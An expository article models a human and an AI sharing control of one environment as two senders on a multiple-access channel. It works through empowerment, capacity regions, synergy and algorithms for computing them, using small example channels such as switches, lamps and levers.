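# Humans and AI systems as two senders on one channel: when shared control is zero-sum and when it is not

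## Two agents acting on one environment as a communication channel

When two agents act on the same environment at the same time, the resulting state depends on both actions, and often neither agent can determine it alone. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one quantity reveals about another, can describe this by treating each agent's action as a signal, the environment as a noisy channel, and the resulting state as the channel's output. When a person and an AI system share control of something, we can then measure, in bits, how much influence each can have while the other is also acting.

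In a car with a lane-keeping system, the driver turns the wheel while a motor controlled by the system pushes the same steering rack, and the front wheels end up at one angle. Any push the driver did not foresee moves the wheels away from where she would have put them, which suggests that the system can gain influence over the steering only at her expense. If the system controlled the headlights instead, both could have their full effect at once. Whether more influence for one means less for the other therefore depends on how their actions combine, and we can compute the answer if we can write that combination as a table of probabilities.

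Here A is the human's action, B is the AI's action and R is the outcome. The table of probabilities p(r|a,b) gives the chance of outcome r when the human does a and the AI does b.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

It is easiest to begin with one agent and one bit. At a fork in the road a driver steers left or right; call her choice X. The entropy of X is the uncertainty about it before anyone observes it:

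H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If she is equally likely to go either way, the entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. If she goes left nine times in ten it is 0.47 bits, and if she always goes left it is zero. Let Y be the branch on which the car ends up. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X, and mutual information is the difference between the two:

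I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

In a car that always goes where she steers, H(Y|X) is zero, and the outcome carries all the information in her choice. Now suppose a fault makes the car take the wrong branch one time in four. If she chooses each branch equally often, the outcomes are also evenly split and H(Y) is still 1 bit, but someone who knows her choice is still 0.81 bits uncertain about the outcome, so the mutual information is only 0.19 bits. The fault removes about four fifths of the information because the outcome doesn't show whether the fault occurred.

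Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the input can produce:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

| How often the car takes the wrong branch | Bits if she goes left half the time | Bits if left nine times in ten | Bits if always left | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |
| One time in four | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

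Mutual information depends on both the driver's habits and the car, while capacity depends only on the car. Capdepuy's (2010) doctoral thesis at the University of Hertfordshire, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, uses the same one-bit channel to connect capacity with control. The outcome can have at most 1 bit of entropy. A driver who commits to one branch reduces this to zero in the sound car, but only to 0.81 bits in the faulty one. In this example, the faulty car's 0.19 bits are both the most information the outcome can carry about her choice and the most uncertainty she can remove from the outcome.

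For channels with more inputs, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum. It starts by giving all actions equal probability. For each action, it computes how far the resulting distribution of outcomes is from the average distribution. It then raises the probability of the actions that differ most, lowers the rest, and repeats until the probabilities settle. An action that starts with probability zero stays at zero, as if the agent did not have it.

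The probabilities in the table must describe what each action causes. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the measure of that name, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) insist on finding them by intervening on the action and watching the result, because a record of past behaviour can mislead. For example, a lane-keeping motor pushes on bends, where cars turn anyway, so a log of many journeys would show high mutual information between the motor's push and the car's path even if the motor were too weak to move the steering rack.

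### Empowerment: what an agent could do

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, turned capacity into a measure of an agent's influence. They took the agent's actions as the input of the channel and its own later sensor readings as the output, and gave the capacity of that channel the name empowerment:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of one or more actions, and S is what the agent senses afterwards. The measure was designed so that any organism or robot could seek to increase it without a designer specifying a task. It was modelled partly on the board game Othello, where players who keep more moves open tend to do better. Counting moves is too crude in general, because different actions can have the same result and a single action can have several possible results, and capacity takes both into account.

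In a world without chance, the formula for empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, as Salge and colleagues derive. If an agent on an open grid can step north, south, east or west, or stay put, it can reach five squares in one step, which gives it 2.32 bits of empowerment. Two steps allow 25 sequences of actions but lead to only 13 different squares, which gives 3.70 bits. In a corner, the agent can reach only three squares in one step, which gives 1.58 bits.

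Empowerment does not count influence that the agent cannot perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who can make one particular neuron fire. A neurosurgeon might notice this, but if the person never perceives the effect, directly or indirectly, she will never know that she has this control. Empowerment is zero in environments where every action leads to the same sensor reading, or to a random one, however clever the agent is.

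Empowerment measures potential influence. The driver who always turns left sends no information, but her capacity in the sound car is still 1 bit because she could have turned right. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that the maximum assumes a controller free to choose any action, regardless of the strategy the agent actually follows. A human who shares control with a machine can therefore have high empowerment without ever touching the controls.

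Capdepuy observes that an agent's own policy does not change its capacity, but a second agent's policy can, an effect he calls interference. The fault in the car could be replaced by a second agent, a steering system that reverses the driver's choice one time in four. If she cannot tell when it will do so, her influence is 0.19 bits, as before. If she knows each time, she can steer the opposite way when needed and has the whole bit back. She would also keep the whole bit if the system reversed her every time, since she would always know what it would do. In this example, she loses influence because the system is unpredictable, not because it opposes her. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports a matching result for several agents moving in continuous space. Contact with an agent whose behaviour one cannot predict accurately lowers one's own empowerment, so agents that maximise empowerment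 avoid each other.

### The multiple-access channel

The driver and the lane-keeping system are agents whose actions are noise to each other, so a calculation from only one agent's perspective cannot show how much control both could have at the same time. Communication engineers faced this problem decades earlier, with radio transmitters instead of agents.

Two agents acting on one environment can be modelled as a multiple-access channel, in which several senders are connected to the same receiver. Ahlswede's *Coding for the Multiple-Access Channel* describes it as one of the simplest generalisations of the ordinary channel. With two senders, the channel is fully specified by the table p(r|a,b), which gives the probability that the receiver gets r when the senders transmit a and b. El Gamal and Cover give the example of ground stations that all transmit to one satellite. The aim is for each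 station to send as fast as it can, but the satellite has to recover every message from the single mixed signal it receives.

The idea goes back to Claude Shannon's *Two-Way Communication Channels* (1961), which studied two parties who send to each other over one shared channel. Shannon mentioned in passing the case of several inputs and one output, and wrote that "a complete and simple solution of the capacity region has been found" for it. According to *The Road to Next-Generation Multiple Access* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024), he never published the solution, and nobody knows which one he had in mind. Rudolf Ahlswede presented a solution in 1971 at a symposium in Tsahkadzor, Armenia, and Henry Liao gave another in his 1972 doctoral thesis at the University of Hawaii. TU Berlin's *References & Further Reading* lists the two as independent proofs, Ahlswede's using combinatorial methods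 and Liao's using randomly chosen codes.

The capacity region is the set of all pairs of rates at which the two senders can transmit at once. *Network information theory for classical-quantum channels* (2012) treats the trade-off between those rates as the key aspect of the problem. Two senders can overlap partly because the receiver can decode their messages one after the other. It first works out one sender's message while treating the other's signal as noise. Then it removes the effect of that message from what it received and reads the second sender's message over a cleaner channel. Interference from a signal that the receiver has already identified does no further harm, much as the contrary steering system did no harm to a driver who knew what it would do.

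Engineers have often chosen to avoid the overlap. The first generation of mobile telephones gave each user a separate frequency, and the second gave each user a separate time slot. Liu and colleagues describe such schemes as simple but often wasteful of the shared resource. In shared control, the human and the machine can similarly operate different things or take turns. These arrangements prevent the two from interfering with each other, but they do not necessarily give both as much influence as the environment would allow.

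### How the channel came to describe agents

Capdepuy's thesis extended the analysis from transmitters to agents. Its chapter on interference starts with two agents pulling in opposite directions and treats their shared environment as a communication channel. The later paper *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) develops this model.

A single agent repeatedly senses its environment and acts on it, which changes what it senses next. When two agents share an environment, their actions A and B both affect its next state R, and information about those actions can reach either agent's sensors only through R. The data processing inequality, a rule from information theory, states that a noisy copy of something can never contain more information about its causes than the original did. Any information about the two actions that R does not preserve is therefore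 lost to both agents, however good their sensors are.

A limit on the channel's total capacity does not by itself make control zero-sum. If a hypothetical steering rack can settle at only eight distinguishable angles, the driver and the lane-keeping system together can put at most 3 bits per step into the angle, no matter how finely either can act. If the driver is using all 3 bits, the system can have some only if she gives some up. But in another design with the same limit, her movements select one of four coarse positions and the motor only trims each position to one of two finer settings. She then has 2 bits and the system has 1, and neither loses anything to the other.

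To get from the crossed loops to a channel that they could analyse, Capdepuy and colleagues simplified heavily:

- Both agents see the full resulting state. The authors defend this by noting that real sensors deliver a degraded copy of the state, so the information that enters R is an upper limit on what the agents can sense. For a real driver, who sees the road but not every reading inside the car, the results are best cases.
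- Only one step takes place. Each agent acts once, at the same time as the other, and the calculation stops there. Longer exchanges, in which agents react to what they see, need directed information, a version of mutual information that respects the order of events.
- The environment starts in one fixed state. A car at walking pace and the same car at motorway speed are two different channels.
- The environment has no memory, so R depends only on the two actions just taken.

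The paper also combines everything that both agents know from the past into one common source. Any correlation between A and B must come from this source. Removing it leaves exactly the engineers' multiple-access channel with two independent senders.

The 2012 model fixes the starting state, which gives both agents knowledge that can raise their empowerment. For example, if a lever steers a car left in one mode and right in the other, and the modes are equally common, then pulling the lever gives no information, averaged over both modes, about where the car goes. Empowerment is therefore zero for an agent that doesn't know the mode, but 1 bit for one that does. Salge and colleagues state the general rule that empowerment computed without knowledge of the state is never higher than the average for an agent that knows it. The 2012 authors fixed the start to study coordination by itself, and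 they say it is not clear whether their results extend to other situations. They name partial sensing, environments with memory and more than two agents as cases still to examine.

### Reading the senders as a human and an AI

Capdepuy and colleagues built the model for two generic agents, or for a single agent with two actuators, such as a robot with two arms. The same table p(r|a,b) describes both cases. Treating one sender as a human and the other as an AI is an application of their work, not one of its findings.

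The formulas can be applied to a human and a machine because they require only that two actions jointly determine an outcome. They are symmetric in the two agents, so they give no reason to protect the human's influence rather than the machine's, and anyone who thinks the human's should come first has to justify that on other grounds. The model also assumes that each agent acts once, at the same time as the other. A lane-keeping system can make many corrections in the time a driver takes to react once, so any choice of time step will suit one of them badly.

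It is uncertain whether anyone has since published the human–AI version under the name of the multiple-access channel. The closest later papers take other approaches. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) studies computer-controlled game characters that act to raise their own empowerment while either raising or lowering another agent's. *AvE* (2020) is the closest in subject. It treats a machine's help to a person, including cases where both steer the same device, as an empowerment problem, and tests the idea with real users in a simulated remote-control task. However, it defines empowerment using a channel with only one sender, from a sequence of actions to a final state. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) adds a bystander whose empowerment can fall as an assistant helps its user.

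*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) is the closest work in method. It puts several agents on one channel, but the agents are generic and the channel is an interference channel, in which each sender has its own receiver. Each agent tries to influence its own future state and treats the other agents' actions as noise. The method searches for an equilibrium at which no agent can raise its own capacity by changing only its own actions. The multiple-access model instead has one outcome R that both parties see in full, and the analyst can study what the two could achieve together as well as what each gets when both act in their own interest.

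## Writing down the channel and measuring each agent's share

An analyst has to write down the table p(r|a,b) before applying any formula. Capdepuy and colleagues worked through a case small enough to follow by hand, with two agents in a corridor one tile wide. The agents could be a person and an AI, each driving a cart. Both carts move at the same time, each going one tile left or right. They cannot share a tile, and if they drive at each other from neighbouring tiles, both stay where they are. The human's cart starts on tile 2 and the AI's on tile 3.

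### From a situation to a table

The analyst begins by listing each agent's actions. The list should include actions the agent never takes in practice, because capacity is a maximum over everything on the list. Doing nothing also counts as an action. The agents in the corridor do not interfere with each other's influence when they can only move left or right, but when Capdepuy and colleagues also let them stay put, agents on neighbouring tiles began to interfere.

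Next the analyst chooses the outcome R. If R records the positions of both carts, the four combinations of actions lead to four different outcomes:

| Human's cart | AI's cart | Tiles afterwards (human, AI) | Side by side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 1, 2 | Yes |
| Left | Right | 1, 4 | No |
| Right | Left | 2, 3 | Yes |
| Right | Right | 3, 4 | Yes |

Anyone who sees the two positions can tell what both drivers did, even after a collision. The AI's choice can affect where the human's cart ends up, but the positions still show which way she steered, because steering left and steering right never lead to the same two positions. Each driver therefore has a full bit of influence at the same time. Capdepuy and colleagues expect readers to find this odd, and reply that the carts interfere only in the everyday sense.

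Now suppose we care only whether the carts end up side by side, as in the last column. R then has two possible values, so the drivers together can put at most 1 bit into it, down from 2. If the AI goes left, the carts end up side by side whatever the human does, so her choice matters only if the AI goes right. Likewise, the AI's choice matters only if she goes left. The corridor is the same, but the coarser outcome has turned two separate influences into one contested influence.

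Too much detail in R can also mislead. If R includes the position of the human's own joystick, she has full influence over R even when the joystick is disconnected from the cart. The resolution of R should match the differences that matter to the people concerned. The analyst has to justify the choice of resolution, because it can determine whether the situation looks zero-sum.

Continuous outcomes need a resolution limit, because an angle measured without error could carry infinitely many bits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* adds noise to each agent's sensor and caps the strength of its actions, which keeps the capacity finite. The modeller also chooses which parts of the future state each sensor measures.

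The next step is to choose the time window. Capdepuy distinguishes how many actions the agent takes from how far ahead it looks at the results. For example, someone might turn a thermostat once and check the temperature an hour later. The window can determine whether the analysis finds any conflict. When the carts start with two empty tiles between them, they cannot meet in one step, and Capdepuy and colleagues find no interference. In two steps they could collide. Longer windows need much larger tables because each "action" becomes a whole sequence. With two moves per step and ten steps, each driver has 1,024 sequences, so the table needs over a million rows.

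Finally, the analyst fills in the probabilities. Each row of the table belongs to one combination of actions, and its entries add up to 1. In the corridor, most rows contain a single 1. But if one empty tile separates the carts and both drive at it, each cart gets the tile half of the time, so that row has two entries of ½. Where no known rules give these probabilities, the analyst has to estimate them from trials in which someone deliberately sets both actions, including combinations that the two agents' habits would never produce.

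### Four example channels

The four small channels below show most of what can happen when two agents share an outcome. In each table, the rows are the human's action, the columns are the AI's action, and the cells give R.

In the two lamps channel, each agent controls its own lamp and R shows both. Capdepuy calls this the binary symmetric channel.

| Two lamps | AI: 0 | AI: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human: 0 | Both off | Only the AI's on |
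| Human: 1 | Only the human's on | Both on |

R works like a staircase light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom. It is 0 (off) if the two actions match and 1 (on) if they differ. Logicians call this rule XOR.

| Switch | AI: 0 | AI: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human: 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Human: 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose two agents push a lever that has two positions. If they push in the same direction, the lever goes that way. If they push in opposite directions, it ends up in either position with equal probability. Capdepuy calls this channel "totalistic" because only the sum of the two actions matters.

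| Lever | AI: 0 | AI: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human: 0 | 0 | 0 or 1, half the time each |
| Human: 1 | 0 or 1, half the time each | 1 |

In the agreement channel, each agent picks one of n options. If both pick the same option, R is that option, and otherwise nothing happens. For example, a company might place an order only if the human and the AI choose the same supplier. The table shows the case of two options.

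| Agreement channel, n = 2 | AI: option 1 | AI: option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human: option 1 | Option 1 | Nothing happens |
| Human: option 2 | Nothing happens | Option 2 |

Capdepuy studied the two-option version as the binary erasure channel. Communication engineers call it the binary adder channel, which *Spatially Coupled Codes over the Multiple Access Channel* (2011) describes as the simplest channel with two synchronised users. The receiver gets the sum of two binary inputs. A sum of 0 or 2 reveals both inputs, while a sum of 1 reveals only that they differed.

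### Three measures of the human's share

Even with a complete table, there are several correct measures of the human's influence, depending on what the person interpreting R knows about the AI's action.

Suppose first that this person knows only how often the AI takes each action. The AI's choice then acts as noise, and the analyst averages over it to get an ordinary channel with one sender:

p(r|a) = Σ p(b) p(r|a,b)

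The human's unknown-action influence is the capacity of this channel, the maximum of I(A;R) over p(a). It is calculated for a fixed AI policy, which need not be the one that would hurt the human most.

In the switch example, suppose the AI plays 1 with probability q. If the human plays 0, the light is on with probability q. If she plays 1, it is on with probability 1 − q. Either way, someone who knows her action still has h(q) bits of uncertainty about the light, where h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q. She does best by playing 0 and 1 equally often. R then has one full bit of entropy, and she gets 1 − h(q) bits.

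| How often the AI plays 1 | Human's unknown-action influence on the switch, in bits |
|---|---|
| Never (idle AI) | 1 |
| One time in ten | 0.53 |
| One time in four | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| Always | 1 |

The row for one time in four matches the driver whose steering system reversed her choice at that rate, because reversing a choice is the same as flipping the second switch.

Now suppose that whoever interprets R also knows what the AI did, for instance from a log. The human's known-action influence is

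I(A;R|B) = Σ p(b) I(A;R|B=b)

On the switch, anyone who knows the AI's action and sees the light can work out the human's action. If she plays 0 and 1 equally often, her known-action influence is 1 bit for every q, even when the AI plays at random and her unknown-action influence is zero.

Capdepuy and colleagues point out that an agent cannot know what another agent is doing at the same moment unless both draw on a common source of information, so the known-action figure is usually available only afterward. If the human learns the AI's action before she moves, she can also adapt to it. On the lever with a random AI, she gets at most 0.31 bits when the AI's push is known only afterward, and 0.32 bits when she sees it in advance and pushes the same way three times in five.

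The remaining measure concerns an observer who sees only R, over many rounds, and wants to recover what both agents did. The observer knows beforehand which sequences of actions each agent might use. If the human picks one of 2ᵐ sequences for a run of N rounds, her rate is m/N bits per round. Her decoded rate is the rate at which the observer can still identify her sequence, and the AI's as well, with a chance of error that shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. If the two choose their actions independently, with fixed frequencies, the rates have to satisfy

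human's rate ≤ I(A;R|B)

AI's rate ≤ I(B;R|A)

human's rate + AI's rate ≤ I(A,B;R)

The proof in *Network information theory for classical-quantum channels* shows why there are three conditions. The observer can get the human's sequence wrong, the AI's, or both, and each condition keeps one of these mistakes rare. An observer who works out both sequences together can reach any pair of rates that the conditions allow, without the agents having to take turns.

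The decoded rate is not a single number, because it depends on the AI's rate. If the AI follows a schedule that the observer already knows, its rate is zero and the human's can be as high as I(A;R|B), however random the schedule looks to everyone else. If the AI sends as much as it can, which is I(B;R|A), the most that remains for the human is

I(A,B;R) − I(B;R|A) = I(A;R)

With the frequencies held fixed, the known-action figure is therefore the top of a range and the unknown-action figure is the bottom. On the switch, when both agents play 0 and 1 equally often, the range runs from 0 to 1 bit, and the two rates can never add up to more than 1 bit. On the agreement channel with two options, the range runs from 0.5 to 1 bit.

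### Potential and exercised influence

Unknown-action influence is the human's empowerment, so it depends on the AI's policy but not on her own. Her exercised influence is the mutual information at the frequencies with which she actually takes each action, so it depends on both policies. Capdepuy calls this quantity the actual information flow.

On the switch, the two come apart as follows, in bits:

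| Human plays 1 | AI plays 1 | Human's potential | AI's potential | Human's exercised | AI's exercised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | Never | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One time in ten | One time in ten | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Half the time | Half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If neither agent touches its switch, each could set the light as it pleased, so each has 1 bit of potential influence, although the light can hold only 1 bit. Both figures can be correct because each describes what one agent could do if the other carried on as it was, a condition that fails once both start to act. When the human starts to set her switch at random, her potential influence stays at 1 bit and the AI's falls to zero.

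A test of the human's empowerment while the AI is on standby therefore measures her empowerment only under the standby policy. If the AI later begins to act unpredictably, her 1 bit can fall to zero even though her switch still works and the wiring is unchanged.

An analyst also has to decide whether to calculate with the policy the AI actually follows or the one it would have at the kind of equilibrium that *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* computes. Choosing the equilibrium policy does not give a single answer for the switch, which has more than one equilibrium. If both agents play at random, each has zero bits and neither can gain by changing only its own policy. If the human plays at random and the AI is idle, the human has 1 bit and the AI has zero, but the AI still cannot gain by changing only its own policy.

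Exercised influence is just as easy to misread in records of past behaviour. Capdepuy recounts an example by Ay and Polani in which one random bit determines both inputs of an XOR. In the staircase example, the human and the AI both flip their switches whenever the same bell rings, so the light never changes. In a log of many days, the light would carry no information about either agent's action, and neither switch would seem to work. If an experimenter sets the AI's switch independently of the bell and records its position, a full bit flows from the bell through the human's action to the light. The original log contained only the combinations in which the actions matched, so it lacked half of the table p(r|a,b).

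### Synergy

The gap between known-action and unknown-action influence has a name of its own. An observer who has both B and R has a certain amount of information about A, and the chain rule of information theory allows one to count it in either order:

I(A;B) + I(A;R|B) = I(A;R) + I(A;B|R)

Moving terms across gives

I(A;R|B) − I(A;R) = I(A;B|R) − I(A;B)

Capdepuy calls this quantity synergy. All its terms must use the same action frequencies. The right-hand side does not change if A and B trade places, so the gap is the same size for the human and the AI, even when one has far more influence than the other. If the two act independently, I(A;B) is zero and synergy equals I(A;B|R), which measures how much seeing the outcome links the two actions. In the switch example, someone who sees that the light is off knows that the actions matched and can deduce either one from the other.

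Synergy also completes the account of what the two agents send together:

I(A,B;R) = I(A;R) + I(B;R) + synergy

For agents that choose each action equally often and independently, the example channels give these values in bits:

| Channel | Unknown-action influence, each agent | Known-action influence, each agent | Synergy | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lamps | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Switch | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
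| Lever | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| Agreement channel, n = 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

*Spatially Coupled Codes over the Multiple Access Channel* reports the same 0.5, 1 and 1.5 bits for the adder channel. It also covers a receiver that loses a fraction ε of the outcomes, which multiplies all three numbers by 1 − ε. An incomplete record of outcomes would therefore reduce both agents' influence by the same factor, and synergy would still make up a third of the total.

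Here "synergy" measures the capacity that the agents have to divide between them, although the everyday word suggests a benefit from working together. Rosas, Ntranos and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding interdependency through complex information sharing*, rewrite the three conditions on the rates in these terms. Each sender has a private portion of the channel, equal to its unknown-action influence, which the other cannot take away. The synergy is additional capacity that either sender can use or that they can split. All the capacity is private on the two lamps, while on the switch none is and the agents have to share the single bit. On the agreement channel, each agent has half a bit to itself, and another half bit is open to both.

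This division holds only for the action frequencies used to calculate it. If the AI on the switch is idle, the human has 1 bit whether or not anyone knows the AI's action, so the synergy is zero even though control of the switch is fully contested. Capdepuy therefore calculates synergy at the frequencies that maximize I(A,B;R) for independent agents, which gives 1 bit for the switch and 0 for the two lamps. He leaves open whether this is a reliable test for interference in general.

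If the agents' actions are correlated, synergy can be negative. Suppose the AI on the two lamps copies whatever the human does. R still contains 1 bit about her action, but someone who knows the AI's action learns nothing more about hers from the lamps, so the synergy is −1 bit. The difference then measures redundancy. Redundancy and synergy can also cancel. If the agents have a pair of lamps on which the AI copies the human and a staircase light on which they act independently and at random, the lamps contribute −1 bit and the staircase light contributes +1 bit, for a total of zero. Rosas and colleagues keep redundancy and synergy as separate quantities for this reason, but note that researchers still disagree about how to separate the information two variables give about a third into these parts for arbitrary systems.

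### False verdicts from mixed measures

Adding up the agents' known-action influences can hide a conflict between them. On both the switch and the two lamps, each agent's known-action influence is 1 bit. The sum is 2 bits, which suggests that both agents could have their full effect at once. That is true for the lamps, but for the switch the sum counts the same bit twice, because the light has only two states. Adding the potential influence of two idle agents leads to the same mistake.

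The opposite error arises on the agreement channel with two options. If an idle AI always picks option 1 and a human picks each option half the time, she exercises 1 bit of influence, since she decides whether option 1 or nothing happens. When the AI starts to choose at random too, her exercised influence falls to 0.5 bits and the AI's rises from 0 to 0.5, so the AI seems to have gained exactly what she lost. But together they now send 1.5 bits. An observer who decodes both can recover the AI's sequence at 0.5 bits per round, remove its effect, and then read the human's at 1 bit per round. By that measure, the AI has gained 0.5 bits without any loss to the human.

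If the analyst uses unknown-action influence for the human and known-action influence for the AI, the human's influence on the same channel is 0.5 bits and the AI's is 1 bit. The AI appears to have twice the human's influence, although the table is symmetric and both follow the same policy. This mistake is easy to miss because the sum, 1.5 bits, is correct.

Shares of control are harder to measure when the human sees the AI's action before choosing her own. On the switch, she can set the light however she likes, by matching the AI to turn it off and doing the opposite to turn it on. Suppose the AI plays at random and she wants the light on half the time, regardless of what the AI does. Her action is then statistically independent of the light, so I(A;R) is zero, while I(B;R|A) is 1 bit. The human decides the light every time, but reading these numbers as shares of control would attribute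 all of the control to the AI.

The table was built from the wrong list of actions. If the human can respond to what the AI does, her options are rules for setting her switch rather than switch positions. On the staircase she has four rules: always 0, always 1, copy the AI, and do the opposite. In a table with these four rows, the light is always off under "copy" and always on under "opposite", so her capacity is 1 bit whatever policy the AI follows.

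## Computing the capacity region and reading the trade-off

Write R_A and R_B for the decoded rates of the human and the AI. For independent actions at fixed frequencies, the three conditions on them are:

R_A ≤ I(A;R|B)

R_B ≤ I(B;R|A)

R_A + R_B ≤ I(A,B;R)

The rate pairs that meet all three conditions usually fill a pentagon on a graph with the human's rate on the horizontal axis and the AI's on the vertical axis. The axes form two of its sides. The first condition adds a vertical edge on the right, and the second adds a horizontal edge at the top. The third cuts off the top right corner with an edge that slopes down at 45 degrees.

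The ends of that sloping edge matter most. Bühler and Wunder (2009), in *On Capacity Computation for the Two-User Binary Multiple-Access Channel*, write them in terms of mutual information:

| Corner | Human's rate | AI's rate | Whose sequence the observer decodes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the human | I(A;R\|B) | I(B;R) | The AI's |
| Best for the AI | I(A;R) | I(B;R\|A) | The human's |

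It is better to be decoded second, after the observer has removed the other agent's effect.

For example, in the agreement channel with two options, if both agents pick each option half the time, the conditions are R_A ≤ 1, R_B ≤ 1 and R_A + R_B ≤ 1.5, so the corners lie at (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). To reach (1, 0.5), the observer works out the AI's sequence first. In about half the rounds, the human happens to pick the same option and the outcome reveals the AI's choice. In the other rounds nothing happens, so about half the AI's sequence is missing. The observer can fill the gaps if the AI restricts itself to about 2^(N/2) of the 2^N sequences it could play in N rounds, chosen so that the visible half is almost always enough to tell them apart. This gives the AI a rate of half a bit per round. Once the observer knows the AI's whole sequence, every round reveals the human's choice, because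 she picked the other option whenever nothing happened. She can therefore use all 2^N sequences, which gives her a full bit per round.

The agents can reach a point between the corners by sharing time. If they use the codes for one corner in half the rounds and the codes for the other corner in the rest, each averages 0.75 bits. The agents and the observer have to agree on the schedule in advance, but the environment does not change.

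### From one pentagon to the whole region

On the agreement channel, no other independent frequencies would raise any of the three limits, so this pentagon is the whole capacity region. On the lever, each choice of frequencies gives a different pentagon, and none contains all the others. If both agents push each way half the time, the human's rate can be at most 0.311 bits. If the AI always pushes the same way, the human can get 0.322 bits by pushing with it three-fifths of the time, but the AI's rate is then zero. The capacity region is the union of all the pentagons, together with every point that time sharing between them can reach.

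These points lie on the boundary of the lever's region:

| Arrangement on the lever | Human's rate | AI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI always pushes the same way | 0.322 | 0 |
| Both push at random, observer decodes the AI first | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| Both push at random, observer decodes the human first | 0.189 | 0.311 |
| Human always pushes the same way | 0 | 0.322 |

Between the first two rows, the human loses about 0.01 bits and the AI gains 0.19. Between the middle two, the human loses one bit for each bit the AI gains. Along this whole boundary, one sender can gain only if the other loses, but the ratio of loss to gain varies a great deal.

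Bühler and Wunder trace a boundary like this by weighting each agent's rate and looking for the frequencies that maximise the weighted sum. Equal weights give the total capacity, and a heavier weight on the human's rate gives points that favour her. A weighted sum over a pentagon always peaks at a corner, so only the corners need checking.

When each agent has two actions, brute force is enough to compute the capacity region. Capdepuy sampled the two agents' action frequencies in steps of one hundredth, which makes about 10,000 combinations. With three actions each, the same step size gives more than 26 million, and the number grows steeply with each added action.

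### Searching for the total capacity

For larger tables the analyst needs something better than a grid. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm works for one sender because the problem has no false summits: from any start that gives every action some probability, the search climbs to the capacity. In 2004 Rezaeian and Grant published a version for several senders, which Capdepuy's thesis restates. It starts with some frequencies for each agent and gives every action of the human a score:

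D(a) = Σ p(b) Σ p(r|a,b) log₂ [p(r|a,b) / p(r)]

The inner sum, over outcomes r, measures how far the outcomes of (a,b) differ from the average outcomes. The outer sum averages this over the AI's current behaviour. The algorithm multiplies each p(a) by 2^D(a), rescales the results to sum to 1, and then does the same for the AI, using the human's new frequencies. It repeats the two updates until nothing changes. With a single sender, this is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

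The method applies directly if neither agent has more actions than R has values. Otherwise the analyst has to drop actions until that is true, run the algorithm on every reduced table and keep the largest result. If each agent has ten actions and the outcome is yes or no, there are 2,025 reduced tables, each with two actions per agent.

Capdepuy warns that the search can get stuck at a uniform start. Suppose the staircase light has a loose contact, so that it is off when the switches match and comes on only half the time when they differ. If the AI sets its switch at random, the switches differ half the time whatever the human does, so both of her actions get the same score. The same holds for the AI's actions when she chooses at random. The algorithm therefore stays at 0.311 bits, below the total capacity of 0.322 bits. The agents reach that capacity when their switches differ two times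 in five, which happens if each plays 1 about 28 per cent of the time or each plays 0 about 28 per cent of the time. These two solutions are equally far from the uniform start, and the search moves towards neither. Starting with slightly uneven frequencies solves the problem.

A worse difficulty is that the problem is not convex. The mutual information I(A,B;R) is concave in the joint distribution p(a,b), so every local maximum is a global one. But the search is limited to distributions in which the two actions are independent, and mixing two of these can produce a distribution in which they are dependent. If both agents always play 0 on half of the days and always play 1 on the other half, their actions are independent on any given day. Averaged over all the days, though, each agent plays both actions and the two always match, so their actions are dependent.

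False summits can therefore appear. Bühler and Wunder constructed one in a channel with two actions each and two outcomes. The table gives the chance that R is 1:

| | AI: action 1 | AI: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human: action 1 | 0.667 | 0.25 |
| Human: action 2 | 0.001 | 0.625 |

Three arrangements satisfy the usual conditions for a maximum, under which every action an agent uses has the same score and no unused action has a higher one. In the best, the AI always plays action 1 and the human sends about 0.46 bits. In another, the human always plays action 2 and the AI sends about 0.42 bits. This is a local maximum, where any small change lowers the total. In the third, both agents vary their actions and together send about 0.41 bits. This is a saddle point, where the total rises in some directions and falls in others. A search that ended at the local maximum would underestimate the total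 capacity by about a tenth and choose the wrong agent to keep to a single action.

Rezaeian and Grant built on a theory that assumed such conditions guarantee a maximum on tables of this size. Bühler and Wunder call that theory partially incorrect. The algorithm can still be useful. *Nonlocal and quantum advantages in network coding for multiple access channels* (2023) compared a generalised Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with an extensive direct search and found the same results on the channels it studied, but it cautions that the algorithm may miss the true total capacity on other channels.

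No method is likely to remove the difficulty entirely. *Playing Games with Multiple Access Channels* (2019) proves that deciding whether a given pair of rates lies in the region is NP-hard if the answer must be accurate to within an error that shrinks with the cube of the number of outcomes. Most computer scientists expect that no algorithm for an NP-hard problem stays fast as the problem grows.

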